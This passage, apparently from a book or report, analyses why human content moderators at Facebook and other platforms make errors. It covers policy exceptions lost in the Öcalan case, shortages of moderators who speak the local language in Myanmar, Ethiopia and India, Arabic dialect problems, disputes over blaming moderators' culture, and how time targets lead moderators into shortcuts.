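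The example uses a steady flow of posts, but interest in a news story is usually greatest at the start. On 25 June 2019 a photograph of a Salvadoran father and his small daughter, who had drowned while trying to enter the United States, became the top news story within an hour. Facebook's rules required moderators to put a warning screen over images of violent death. BuzzFeed News reports that moderators in Phoenix were unsure whether the drownings were violent, since nobody had drowned them deliberately. More than 24 hours after the picture appeared, Cognizant's managers told the moderators to treat the deaths as violent.

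The next morning the managers announced that moderators also had to put a warning screen over a famous photograph of a Syrian boy who drowned in 2015. Until then, the photograph had been exempt as newsworthy. The change treated similar pictures alike, but the managers had reversed a settled decision about one photograph because of a question about another.

When interest fades quickly, even one day's delay leads to many errors. If the same 1,200 affected posts arrive over four days but the number halves each day, from 640 to 320, 160 and 80, an answer that arrives after one day prevents only 560 errors. With a steady flow of 300 posts a day, it would have prevented 900. Faster communication therefore helps most in the first few hours, when policy writers may not yet have decided what they want.

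| Invented example, 1,200 affected posts in four days | Wrong decisions if the answer takes one day | Wrong decisions if it takes four days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steady flow | 300 | 1,200 |
| Flow halves each day | 640 | 1,200 |

The Reynolds exception did last. A year after the actor's death, the BuzzFeed News reporter posted the centrefold on Instagram. Software removed it within seconds, and an appeal brought it back. The moderators who handled appeals apparently remembered the exception, but nobody had built it into the software.

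### An exception lost for three years

Fans of Burt Reynolds noticed the deletions immediately, and the press picked up their complaint. But Facebook took three years to discover that it had lost a policy exception that mattered to far fewer people.

The exception concerned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which has used violence in pursuit of an independent Kurdish state. Turkey has held him on the prison island of Imrali since 1999. Facebook listed both Öcalan and the PKK as dangerous, and its moderators had to remove posts that supported either. According to the Oversight Board's July 2021 decision *Öcalan's isolation*, Facebook wrote guidance in 2017 that let users discuss the conditions of a listed person's imprisonment. It did so partly because of international concern about Öcalan's treatment.

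When Facebook switched to a new review system in 2018, it failed to transfer this guidance. It had not shared the guidance with its whole policy team, so some of the people who might have noticed the loss had never seen it. A copy survived in an annex to the training materials, where moderators would have had trouble finding it during ordinary work. The public rules did not mention the exception, so users could not point out that moderators were ignoring it.

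In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and urged people to talk about ending his isolation, through protests, legal action, reading groups and memes. The post did not mention the PKK, endorse violence or call for Öcalan's release. Software flagged it, and on 12 February a moderator removed it as a call to support him. Facebook told the user that it could not hear an appeal because the pandemic had reduced its capacity, but a second moderator reviewed the post anyway and agreed with the removal. The second review offered little protection because Facebook had left the exception for such posts out of the guidance that moderators normally used.

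The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which took the case on 20 April. Facebook found the 2017 guidance while preparing to explain its decision, and restored the post on 23 April. The Board concluded that without the appeal the mistake might never have been discovered.

The lost guidance may not be the whole explanation. The Board thought the post should have stayed up even without the exception, because calling for discussion of someone's solitary confinement does not support that person's violence. Facebook's public rules did not define "support" until June 2021, but its internal guidelines defined a call to action in support as urging an audience to do something to further a dangerous organisation or its cause. A cautious moderator could stretch that to cover a campaign about its founder's imprisonment. The exception was meant to prevent this reading, so losing it did the most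 harm where the rule was already broad.

Nobody knows how many other posts moderators wrongly removed. Facebook told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to count them. It also did not collect error rates for individual rules within its policy on dangerous people and organisations, or for exceptions that existed only in its internal guidance. An overall accuracy figure could therefore have looked good throughout the three years.

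The Board ordered no further action on the post, which was already back online, but made 12 recommendations. The most urgent was to restore the guidance immediately and train moderators to use it. Facebook had not restored it by 29 June, more than two months after finding it. In its formal response of 6 August, Meta promised to have it fully in place within two weeks. In November, Meta (2021) reported that it had shared updated guidance with its moderation teams worldwide.

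Meta refused a recommendation to check whether the mistake had affected its automated systems. The company uses moderators' answers to its step-by-step review questions to train software that predicts whether new posts break the rules. It argued that the lost guidance belonged to a set of supplementary definitions and examples, not to those questions, so no training data came directly from it.

This doesn't fully address the Board's concern. If a moderator who lacked the guidance wrongly recorded a post about Öcalan's imprisonment as a violation, that answer could still have become training data. Meta says on the same page of its response that the supplementary material makes moderators' decisions more accurate, so its absence probably affected the answers they recorded. The effect may well have been small, but Meta's argument doesn't show that it was.

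In December 2021 Meta added a statement to its public rules that users may discuss the human rights of people on its list, as long as they do not also praise or support those people. Users can now cite this rule when they appeal. Meta also gave moderators new examples of what does and does not count as support.

The Board had also asked Meta to find out whether it had lost any other policies, and to publish a description of each one and how long it had been missing. Meta (2022) reported in March that it had finished this review and that moderators were correctly implementing all its established policies. It had found and corrected two pieces of outdated guidance in training materials, and judged that they had made "little to no impact" on decisions because newer guidance covered the same topics in more detail. It did not name the topics or say how long the old guidance had been there. It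 also declined to publish error rates by region and language for its rules on praise and support, which would have let outsiders test that judgement.

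## Staffing for language and local knowledge

A moderator who knows the current rule well may still misjudge a post because she can't read the language it's written in. A platform can fix this by hiring someone who speaks the language, but fluency won't help if the policy writers have misunderstood the country.

### How a post reaches a reader

Facebook's software sends each reported post to a team chosen by language or by type of violation. According to Silver, reports of content that needs no translation, such as nudity, can go to moderators anywhere, and translation companies help with languages that Facebook doesn't cover around the clock. For posts that depend on context, the company wanted local reviewers, such as Spanish speakers from Mexico rather than Spain for Mexican posts. Meta (2022) gave slurs as an example of why this matters. Its policy on them is the same everywhere, but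 a moderator has to know which words people in her region use as slurs.

Covering a language is expensive when few people use it. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one speaker on duty at all times takes five people on 40-hour weeks, even if most of them have little to do. A platform can save money by grouping speakers of several languages in a regional hub, translating posts with software, or giving them to moderators who read English. It can also leave a language unmoderated. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, found that Meta operated in more than 110 languages but moderated only 70, and usually started moderating new ones during a crisis.

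The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, a group of indigenous Andean languages. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results. The researchers interviewed users, moderators, company staff and language activists, held focus groups, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

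They found that vendors in East Africa mostly hired people from the country where the vendor had an office, to avoid dealing with visas. Kenyans therefore moderated most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania, which has more Kiswahili speakers than Kenya. Applicants had to pass an English test, partly because they would need to read the guidelines in English. Once hired, they also reviewed posts from the United States, Britain and Canada.

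Some moderators in the Tamil study reviewed posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them what the original language was. If the original language is hidden and a threat is mistranslated as a harmless English sentence, the moderator has no reason to doubt it or to ask a colleague who could read the original. A representative of one company said the company had sometimes used software to translate Quechua posts into Spanish. To avoid moderation, some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua what they expected a platform to remove in Spanish.

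### Myanmar

In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation (Stecklow, 2018), found this in messages Facebook employees had sent to a private chat group. Reviewers in Manila also received posts from Myanmar, but none of them spoke Burmese. A person who worked there said that when reviewers couldn't understand possible hate speech, they replied that they didn't know the language and left the problem to Facebook.

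By 2015 Facebook had about four Burmese speakers for 7.3 million users in Myanmar, too few to keep even one on duty at all hours. Accenture then persuaded Facebook that Burmese speakers would be easier to recruit in Kuala Lumpur, and by 2016 the operation had moved there. In June 2018 about 60 people in that operation reviewed posts from Myanmar's 18 million users, or one reviewer for every 300,000 users.

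That was close to Facebook's worldwide average at the time, about 7,500 reviewers for two billion users. But Myanmar needed much more than the average. The year before, the army had committed atrocities against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and hate campaigns on Facebook had contributed to them. Facebook's software also interpreted Burmese poorly, so the company relied heavily on users to report hate speech. A Facebook official told Stecklow that he couldn't say exactly how many Burmese speakers the company had, but that "It's not enough".

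The Manila reviewers at least told Facebook that they couldn't read the posts. A moderator elsewhere told The New York Times about a worse practice, an office-wide rule to approve any post that nobody present could read. The newspaper suggested that this might have contributed to violence in Myanmar and Sri Lanka, where posts encouraging ethnic cleansing routinely stayed up. Facebook replied that any such practice would break its rules, which included procedures for unfamiliar languages. Osofsky thought middle managers at vendors had probably cut corners on their own initiative.

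This account comes from one anonymous moderator, and the newspaper did not name the office or trace any particular post to the rule. It is plausible, though, because former reviewers told Stecklow that they were trained to keep a post up when in doubt, and approving every post they can't read extends that advice. A vendor's accuracy figures might also fail to reveal the practice. If 10 of every 100 unreadable posts break the rules, an office that approves them all will be right 90% of the time while missing every violation. Facebook blames its vendors, but the vendor's managers would have had no unreadable posts to approve if Facebook had sent them to someone who knew the language.

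The same dispute arose over translation software. The New York Times reported that moderators sometimes relied on Google Translate. Facebook (2018) answered that it did not expect them to, since it gave them training and other resources. Both statements can be true, because a moderator with a queue to clear may use Google Translate anyway.

The shortage also affected much larger languages. Michigan Public's *Facebook dithered in curbing divisive user content in India*, an Associated Press report from 2021, describes leaked internal research on anti-Muslim posts in India, Facebook's largest market. The company's researchers found that much of it was "never flagged or actioned" because Facebook lacked moderators and classifiers (software that predicts whether a post breaks a rule) in Hindi and Bengali. Facebook said it had added hate-speech classifiers for Hindi from 2018 and for Bengali in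 2020. Genpact's office in Hyderabad did cover Indian languages, so Facebook presumably had too few moderators rather than none. Without a classifier, moderators would also have seen a post only if a user reported it.

Conditions in Myanmar have since improved, but by how much is uncertain. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 Facebook posts that its researchers judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restricting them. More than half disappeared within a month, before the researchers reported any. After they had reported the rest and appealed against rejections, more than a third of the 232 were still online. The researchers chose the posts themselves, so the figures can't be applied to hate speech in Myanmar generally. Users may also have deleted some of the posts that disappeared. Facebook's rejections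 arrived at such regular intervals that the researchers suspected software was closing some reports at a deadline, in which case the number of Burmese-speaking moderators made no difference to those reports.

### Ethiopian languages in Nairobi

Facebook also used a regional hub for Ethiopia. In Foxglove's *2nd Petitioners Supporting Affidavit* (2022), one of the people suing Meta over violence in the country's civil war swore that moderators in Nairobi handled posts from anywhere in the world in Amharic, Tigrinya, Afan Oromo and Somali, along with Swahili, Hausa, Zulu and other languages.

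According to OPB's *A $1.6 billion lawsuit alleges Facebook's inaction fueled violence in Ethiopia* (2022), the plaintiffs said that Facebook moderated only three of Ethiopia's 85 languages. Meta, quoted in Fortune (2022), named four in which it was developing its ability to catch violations and said that it employed staff with local knowledge. A handful of languages may account for most Ethiopian posts, so it would be more useful to know how many moderators read each language than whether Facebook covered three or four. Meta would not say how many people worked in the moderation hub, which served more than 500 million people.

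These moderators had little help from software. Leaked company documents described by Crisis Group show that the algorithm that detected 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed could not adequately detect it in Amharic or Oromo, the country's most widely used languages. Facebook has since made changes, but Crisis Group could not tell how effective they had been.

Moderators hired for their local knowledge can face threats from the groups whose posts they review. *Court Documents Show Meta Contractor Dismissed Threats to Moderators by Ethiopia Rebels* (Claims Journal, 2024) reports that moderators working on Ethiopia said they had been threatened by members of the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group angered by their work. Evidence in the Kenyan lawsuit indicates that a Meta contractor dismissed the threats. Digital Watch's *Ethiopian content moderators claim neglect by Meta* adds that the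 rebels demanded the return of deleted posts, and that some threats included moderators' names and addresses. The contractor allegedly said the threats were invented before moving one moderator to a safehouse. Moderators whom an armed group can find have a strong reason to leave its posts up, even when the rules require removal. Moderators on another continent would be safer but less likely to understand the posts.

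### When headquarters misreads a country

The leaked rulebook that The New York Times examined contained mistakes that fluent moderators could not have corrected. In one slide, Facebook told moderators that any post degrading an entire religion violated Indian law and should be flagged for removal. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar, said that Indian law prohibits blasphemy only under certain conditions, such as when the speaker intends to inflame violence. In another, Facebook said that Indian law prohibited calls for an independent Kashmir, which some legal scholars dispute, and told moderators to look out for "Free Kashmir", a lawful slogan common among activists.

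Facebook said it was only asking moderators to examine posts with that phrase more closely. But it had also warned them that ignoring violations could get Facebook blocked in India. A moderator who had to weigh one post against that risk would probably remove the post. Even a moderator who knew the slogan was legal would have had to contradict a company slide to leave it up.

Facebook's file on the Balkans was last updated in 2016. It described Ratko Mladić, a Bosnian war criminal whom extremists still celebrate, as a fugitive, although he had been in custody since 2011. One slide called him "Rodney Young", apparently because of Google Translate. Jasmin Mujanović, an expert on the region, pointed out that the guidelines contained little about the ultranationalist groups that were stoking violence there. This fault was more serious than a garbled name, which a moderator can easily ignore,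 because she can't remove support for a group that nobody has listed.

In Myanmar, the mistake concerned Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group that had used Facebook to incite violence against Muslims since 2014. Facebook banned support for the group in April 2018. Months later, its guidelines on hate speech in Myanmar still instructed moderators not to remove such support, and the company corrected them only after The New York Times asked. The newspaper described this as a paperwork error that had kept the group on the site. Facebook objected, saying that "one outdated training deck" had been in circulation but that from April it had searched for and removed posts supporting Ma Ba Tha, and had also acted on users' reports.

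Both sides therefore agree that Facebook gave moderators a wrong instruction, but they disagree about its effect. Activists in Myanmar said that posts supporting the group remained widespread, which suggests that the searches missed many of them or that moderators followed the old deck. Neither side gave a count. By then Facebook had understood the group well enough to ban it, so its mistake after April was failing to update moderators' instructions. It had misjudged the country during the four years before.

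Barrett recommended that platforms directly employ more moderators in at-risk countries who know the local languages. That would have helped with the posts that moderators could not read in 2014. On its own, it would not have solved the problem with the Ma Ba Tha deck, because a Burmese speaker who followed the deck's instructions would still have left up the posts it covered.

Platforms have also tended to staff their policy teams without much regard to language. Elswah and colleagues interviewed several people who shaped policy for regions whose languages many of them did not know. One American policy lead said the team thought about adapting enforcement to Tamil only in a crisis or under government pressure. When questions about language came up, the teams used translation software. Moderators of Quechua content worked with a policy that had been translated from English into Spanish and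 then into Quechua. Some of the offensive terms it covered meant nothing in Quechua, while some real Quechua insults stayed up because they had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no clear rule. The moderators understood these insults but had little power to change the policy.

TikTok tried to build local knowledge into its rules. Its moderators told CDT that it had divided the Middle East and North Africa into three regions, two of which it later merged. They would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but leave it up if it came from Tunisia. Kenyan users, but not Tanzanian users, could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant. One vendor's moderator had instructions to measure visible cleavage in centimetres and apply the limit for the country of origin.

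Local versions of the rules fit local custom more closely, but they also give moderators more to remember. The moderators CDT interviewed often forgot which version applied where, and some could not recall the differences during the interview. They found a single global policy easier to learn. Local rules also put the platform on the side of whoever defines local custom, so a Gulf user can't challenge a dress code by appearing in short sleeves. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site, has its moderators review posts according to each country's norms and context, and CDT found the site's users largely satisfied. But JamiiForums has three million users, and nobody has shown that its method would work for a platform a thousand times larger.

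### One language, many dialects

An Arabic-speaking moderator may not understand every Arabic post. According to Elswah and colleagues, a Tunisian moderator might receive posts in a Gulf dialect, which she knew less well. Recruits took a dialect test after two weeks of training, but moderators said it was easy to pass. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* describes a warning in an internal Facebook study that both the company's moderators and its software struggled with the variety of Arabic dialects.

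The most detailed outside review concerns the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. The Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, looked at individual removals, and analysed internal data on cases in the two languages.

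BSR found wrongful removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Relative to the number of users, wrongful removals were more common in Arabic. Missed violations seemed more common in Hebrew, largely because Meta had no working classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators in the weeks before the crisis. On peak days, cases rose to as much as ten times their usual number, and Meta's staff said the company did not have enough speakers of either language to cope.

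BSR suggested that one possible cause of the wrongful removals was that Meta had sent Arabic posts to moderators who didn't know the dialect. Their mistakes could then have spread to Meta's Arabic classifiers through the training data. Hebrew was less of a problem because it is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country, so a moderator who reads it is likely to know the context too.

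BSR did not measure how many errors came from dialect, and its per-user comparison can't show this. Meta's software detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew. If it flags 100 Arabic posts and 40 Hebrew posts from equal numbers of users, and moderators wrongly remove 10% of each, Arabic speakers lose ten posts and Hebrew speakers lose four, even though the moderators are equally accurate in both languages. BSR also had no data on how often users in each language broke the rules.

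Some of the imbalance came from policy. American law restricts support for listed terrorist organisations, and Meta's list leaned heavily towards groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas, which governed Gaza, was on the list, and Meta made no exception for praising a listed group's work in government. Palestinians were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rule against such praise when they talked about politics, even when moderators understood their Arabic well. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta but several cases of what it called unintentional bias, in which a seemingly neutral policy or process affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

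The clearest failure of local knowledge occurred in Meta's outsourced operations. A worker copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, which hid it from search results. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier. Meta (2022) responded by requiring vendors to send proposed keywords to its own expert teams for approval, which helps only if someone on those teams recognises the name of the mosque.

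Dialect took longer to address. In September 2022 Meta was still testing ways to route Arabic posts, and two years later Meta (2024) listed the work as unfinished. It did say it had routed Arabic posts more appropriately after the attack of 7 October 2023 and added moderation capacity for Hebrew. In November 2024 it launched a system that detects a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. The system also adjusts to changes in demand. Without that, a sudden rise in posts in the Palestinian dialect could overwhelm the moderators who know it while others sit idle. Meta (2025) expects fewer errors, but its final report on BSR's recommendations contains no error rates from before and after the launch.

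Two years after BSR's report, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 said in *Israel and Palestine* that Meta still removed too much about Palestine and left inflammatory Hebrew posts up. Internal documents described in *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, show that Meta considered it "unfeasible" to score the accuracy of some Hebrew decisions because it had no translation. A former employee blamed a lack of Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Meta said it had several systems for measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including Hebrew-speaking auditors. If the former employee is right, the shortage of reviewers both caused errors in Hebrew and made them harder to count.

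In CDT's survey of users across the four languages, 41% of respondents said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, ranging from 22% of Kiswahili users to 58% of Tamil users. The survey can't show whether those decisions were right, and some of the posts probably did break the rules. A low figure is not necessarily a good sign, since a platform that can't read a language will remove few posts written in it. The moderators' accounts are better evidence about staffing because the moderators describe the posts they had to review.

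### Blaming the moderators' culture

Some American managers instead blame errors made abroad on moderators applying their own society's norms rather than the platform's. Roberts heard this about India from several people she interviewed. One said that Indian moderators kept removing pictures of people in bikinis, although the client's guidelines allowed them. In 2016, a former YouTube moderator complained that the company's Indian team had left up a video of schoolboys fighting. YouTube banned footage of fights between minors, but the team had mistaken the boys for adults.

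Sabrina Ahmad, in *Don’t Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*, argues that the charge of cultural bias against Indian moderators is largely unsupported and that unclear policies are the more likely cause of their mistakes. She spent a year at the Oxford Internet Institute interviewing Indian moderators, executives at Indian vendors, and American policy specialists whose platforms sent work to India. An executive described three weeks of training that included the client's culture, and a moderator described 80 to 90 pages of guidelines and daily quality reports. Ahmad points out that American moderators also disagree about hate speech, but people blame the guidelines for those disagreements while attributing an Indian moderator's mistake to culture.

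The case of the schoolboys is weak evidence for the managers' view. The Indian team misjudged the boys' ages, and nothing in the story suggests that it thought children's fights were acceptable. An American moderator might also misjudge the ages of boys in Hyderabad.

The errors over bikini pictures are harder to attribute to a confusing rule, which would probably lead moderators to remove some permitted pictures and leave up some prohibited ones. Repeated errors in one direction suggest another influence, and ideas about modesty are an obvious candidate. One of Ahmad's interviewees, who worked for a large video-streaming platform, said it had removed its India team altogether because the team judged scenes to be sexual when everyone in them was dressed. Ahmad accepts that training sometimes fell short on sexual content. Her evidence that the training worked comes partly from a vendor's executive,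 who had a commercial interest in defending it. But the American complaints are no more impartial, since some American vendors were losing work to India, and one advertised with the line "Outsource to Iowa. Not India."

Fear of losing their jobs could also make moderators err toward removing content. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they make decisions. In a summary published by NRI Affairs, they say that insecure employment leads moderators to reduce long guidelines to a short list of dos and don'ts. A moderator whose list says "no sexual pictures" may remove a photo of someone in a bikini to be safe, regardless of her own view of bikinis.

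Moderators can also apply norms they don't share. Some in the Maghreb told CDT that they approved pictures that were immodest by local custom because an American platform's rules allowed them. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, written standards also increased agreement among the Arab annotators.

Culture and unclear rules may therefore both cause errors. A moderator's upbringing will influence what she considers "sexually suggestive", but it matters much less if the rule lists the body parts that clothing must cover. If so, Ahmad is right about the remedy even if the managers are partly right about the cause. A platform could measure how much culture contributes by giving moderators in India and Iowa the same training and posts and comparing their errors. The platform that removed its India team seems to have assumed that culture was the cause. If the rule was at fault, the next team will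 have had trouble with it too.

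## How much time a decision gets

A moderator may know the current rule and read the language well but have only seconds to decide what a post means. The time varies greatly between offices and affects how much of a rule moderators can apply.

### Reported workloads

On a busy day in Hyderabad, each member of Genpact's nudity and pornography team looked at 2,000 posts in an eight-hour shift, according to the Reuters report published by Firstpost. A moderator who never paused would have had 14.4 seconds for each post. *Judgement call* (University of Queensland, 2025) reports about 1,500 items a shift for Indian moderators working on several platforms, or 19.2 seconds each over eight hours. With an hour of breaks, these times would fall to 12.6 and 16.8 seconds.

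*Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022), an investigation for Time magazine, reported that Sama's moderators in Nairobi were expected to average about 50 seconds a post. A clock started when a moderator opened a post, and managers checked the moderator's average every week. The target could rise to 70 seconds or fall to 36, depending on workload and staffing. Over eight hours, 50 seconds a post comes to 576 posts, compared with 411 at 70 seconds and 800 at 36.

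Moderators in Manila working on Twitter often had to review as many as 1,000 items a day, according to The Washington Post's 2019 investigation *Content moderators at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter see the worst*. Sarah Katz, a contractor at Facebook's headquarters in California, gave the highest figure, up to 8,000 posts a day, in Weber and Seetharaman's *The worst job in tech keeping Facebook clean* (2018).

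The table compares these figures with those for Phoenix and those from a second account from Nairobi. Numbers in italics are calculated for an eight-hour day without breaks.

| Site and year of report | Content | Items a day | Seconds per item | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Menlo Park, 2018 | Facebook posts | Up to 8,000 | *3.6* | Weber and Seetharaman |
| Hyderabad, 2019 | Nudity and pornography on Facebook and Instagram | 2,000 when busy | *14.4* | Firstpost |
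| India, 2025 | Flagged items on several platforms | About 1,500 | *19.2* | University of Queensland |
| Manila, 2019 | Tweets, replies and messages | Up to 1,000 | *28.8* | The Washington Post |
| Nairobi, 2022 | Facebook posts, including long videos | *576* | 50 (target) | Perrigo |
| Nairobi, 2023 | Facebook photos and videos | *411 to 480* | 60 to 70 | Hellerstein |
| Phoenix, 2019 | Facebook and Instagram posts of all kinds | Up to 400 | Under 30 (*72* across the day) | Newton |

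These figures don't all measure the same thing. In Phoenix, Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each of up to 400 posts, or at most 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. The rest of his shift presumably went on breaks, updates, questions and waiting. Dividing his whole shift by 400 gives 72 seconds a post, the figure to compare with Hyderabad's 14.4 seconds. By that measure the Hyderabad team worked five times as fast, but it was checking for nudity, which Silver says a reviewer can usually identify within seconds. Miguel's queue mixed racist jokes, bullying and murder videos.

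Several of the figures are also maximums. Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, which is closer to 300 a day than 400. The company-wide average seems to have been similar. In 2018 Facebook had about 7,500 reviewers and, according to Vice, more than 10 million posts to review each week. That is roughly 270 posts per reviewer a day over a five-day week, so 2,000 or 8,000 a day must have been unusual.

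The two Nairobi accounts may both be right, since 60 to 70 seconds is within the range of Sama's changing target. Nairobi is the best documented of these sites because Perrigo saw performance reviews that measured moderators against the target. Most of the other figures come from what moderators told a reporter or researcher.

### Whether moderators have quotas

Facebook has repeatedly denied setting quotas. Silver wrote in July 2018 that reviewers "aren’t required to evaluate any set number of posts". The company had guidelines on how long different kinds of content might take, but she said it used them to plan staffing and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. In December Facebook added that reviewers' pay did not depend on how much they reviewed. The Washington Post reported that Google and Twitter also denied having quotas.

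Moderators often agree that they have no formal quota but say that monitoring has the same effect. Miguel didn't have one, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. Moderators in Manila said that the pressure to review as many posts as possible worked much like a quota. In Austin, Texas, Accenture's moderators logged in to two systems that tracked their time, one built by Accenture and the other by Facebook. In Dwoskin's *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle*, they said that constant measurement of their accuracy put as much pressure on them as a quota would. By then, Facebook had told its vendors not to press moderators to meet quotas.

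In Nairobi, a slow moderator could expect a reprimand from a team leader and then removal from the Facebook contract for retraining. One moderator, whom Perrigo calls Idris, believed he could eventually lose his job. A Meta spokesman replied that the company asked contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they needed.

An average handling time target differs from a quota because it lets a moderator give more time to a hard post. With a 50-second target, she can spend three minutes on one post if she saves ten seconds on each of 13 others. That is manageable when most of the queue is obvious spam or nudity, but not when most posts depend on context. If she must also stay logged in for eight hours, the target amounts to a quota of about 576 posts a day, even if her employer doesn't call it one.

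Moderators' accounts differ on who is responsible for the time pressure. The Hyderabad moderators said Facebook set their handling-time targets. Idris said the pressure came from Sama's managers, who told him that "the client has seen your AHT [average handling time] is high". Facebook could therefore truthfully deny imposing quotas on individuals while its vendors imposed them to keep the contract.

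Silver told Reuters that Facebook tracked handling time to find out whether it needed more reviewers and whether its policies were clear enough. She acknowledged that some older procedures might have made moderators feel pressured. Both purposes are sensible, since moderators will probably be slow to apply a badly written rule. But if a vendor punishes slowness, moderators will hurry through unclear rules too, and the policy team will no longer be able to use handling time to find those rules.

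### How moderators save time

Some shortcuts are part of the written instructions. In guidelines seen by Perrigo, Facebook told moderators to watch only the first 15 seconds of a video before approving it, as long as the title, transcript, top comments and thumbnail looked innocent and neither users nor software had flagged a particular moment. Meta said this let moderators use their judgement and avoid wasting time on long videos that did not appear to break any rule.

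Perrigo found long Facebook Live videos from Ethiopia in which the incitement came well after the opening. In a two-hour video, a speaker called anyone married to a Tigrayan or an Oromo a traitor and an enemy of the state. An Ethiopian digital-rights group said in March 2021 that it had reported this video and more than 70 others, but the video stayed up for at least three more months. The 15-second guideline is a plausible explanation for the delay, though there is no record of a moderator approving the video after 15 seconds. The shortage of Ethiopian-language moderators could also explain it.

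Moderators in Nairobi who followed the 15-second guideline were applying the rule as Facebook had written it. When moderators invent their own shortcuts, the rule they apply can gradually change without anyone deciding to change it, while the text stays the same. This is called drift. The best-documented account of how it happens comes from Chatterjee and colleagues, who interviewed Indian moderators and watched moderators work by screen-share. Their article *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025) describes three of the shortcuts.

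The first moderator, a 28-year-old who checked audio for an Indian social media platform, could end a live stream or remove a post in two steps, but needed four to de-rank a post, which meant leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. She said she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time." She skipped the items flagged for de-ranking, so posts such as impersonations often stayed at full visibility until another moderator dealt with them.

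The saving is small for a single post but adds up over a shift. If each step takes three seconds and 75 of the 1,500 items in a shift deserve de-ranking, choosing the four-step action every time would take her an extra seven and a half minutes, enough time to clear about 23 other items. The policy writers may have introduced de-ranking as a careful compromise between removing a post and leaving it alone, but the extra steps make it the worst of the three options for a moderator in a hurry.

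The same design can have the opposite result. *Judgement call* reports that on some platforms, moderators were more likely to remove problematic posts than de-rank them because removal took two steps and de-ranking took four. So the extra steps can lead moderators to leave a post fully visible or delete it when the policy writers wanted it de-ranked.

Another moderator used software that highlighted suspect words in yellow as possible violations, which she was supposed to judge in context. Her supervisor instead told her to make sure that none of the highlighted words remained on a profile, and the researchers watched her delete them without considering their context. In effect, she was applying a list of banned words, even if the internal guidelines required her to consider jokes and quotations. A moderator who wanted to check the context might have struggled anyway, because the software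 that fills the queue often separates a post from the conversation around it.

According to the researchers, the lists of dos and don'ts that moderators used instead of the long guidelines consisted of clear-cut violations. Exceptions are therefore likely to disappear first, since they are harder to remember and slower to check. A moderator using such a list might remember to remove threats but forget that a victim may post a threat to condemn it. She may also miss later changes to the guidelines because she no longer looks at them.

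Chatterjee and colleagues describe moderators recognising patterns, drawing on their own perceptions and their colleagues' knowledge, and looking for quicker ways to work. These habits last because experienced moderators apply the judgements they have formed to later posts. The researchers call such decisions "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", meaning that moderators look for an answer that seems reasonable, though another moderator may give a different one. Since moderators also share knowledge, a shortcut that one person finds useful can spread through an office.

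This evidence is stronger than most accounts of drift because the researchers saw what moderators did and heard their reasons. The study can't show how common each shortcut is, and it had no comparison group with the same rules and more time. Other pressures may also have contributed. The moderator who deleted highlighted words was obeying her supervisor and might have done the same with a minute for each profile. The de-ranking case is the clearest example of time pressure because the moderator gave time as her reason and the researchers could count the steps.

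They recommend giving moderators rulebooks they can search quickly, sorting queues by type of violation, and making every action take the same number of steps. Equalizing the steps would take little work and would remove the reason to avoid de-ranking. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), a paper on the design of moderators' tools, suggests that the software could highlight the most relevant part of a complex policy for each post. This would help moderators find exceptions they had forgotten. But if the software highlighted the wrong passage, hurried moderators might follow it as mechanically as they followed the yellow words.

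### Targets built into the software

In 2026 Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, and GIZ, Germany's development agency, published a report on how software manages moderators and the workers who prepare data for AI. They call this algorithmic management. The software queues tasks, records speed, accuracy and idle time, and can trigger a warning or a worker's removal. People still make many of the decisions, and in some workplaces they also assign the tasks.

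The report draws on more than 35 interviews with experts, three meetings with workers, organisers, researchers and others, and earlier publications. One interviewee described a limit of 50 seconds a task. The interviews are anonymous, so this may be independent confirmation of the Nairobi target or another account of the same office. The report's account of performance pressure in moderation relies partly on Chatterjee and colleagues, so it is not fully independent evidence for their findings.

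It adds that, according to one expert, moderators could not skip any of their "tickets", the individual cases in the queue. But the audio moderator in India could skip items that took too long and leave them for somebody else. A moderator who has to decide every case can save time only by choosing the fastest answer. This may explain why slow cases stay up on one platform and come down on another, although nobody has compared the two kinds of queue directly.

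Another interviewee described a worker who could ask a supervisor for a lighter workload when under strain. Aapti Institute warns that workers lose such opportunities when software replaces supervisors. The loss could also affect decisions, because a supervisor can accept that a moderator was slow after a run of difficult posts, but a simple count of completed tasks doesn't account for that difficulty.

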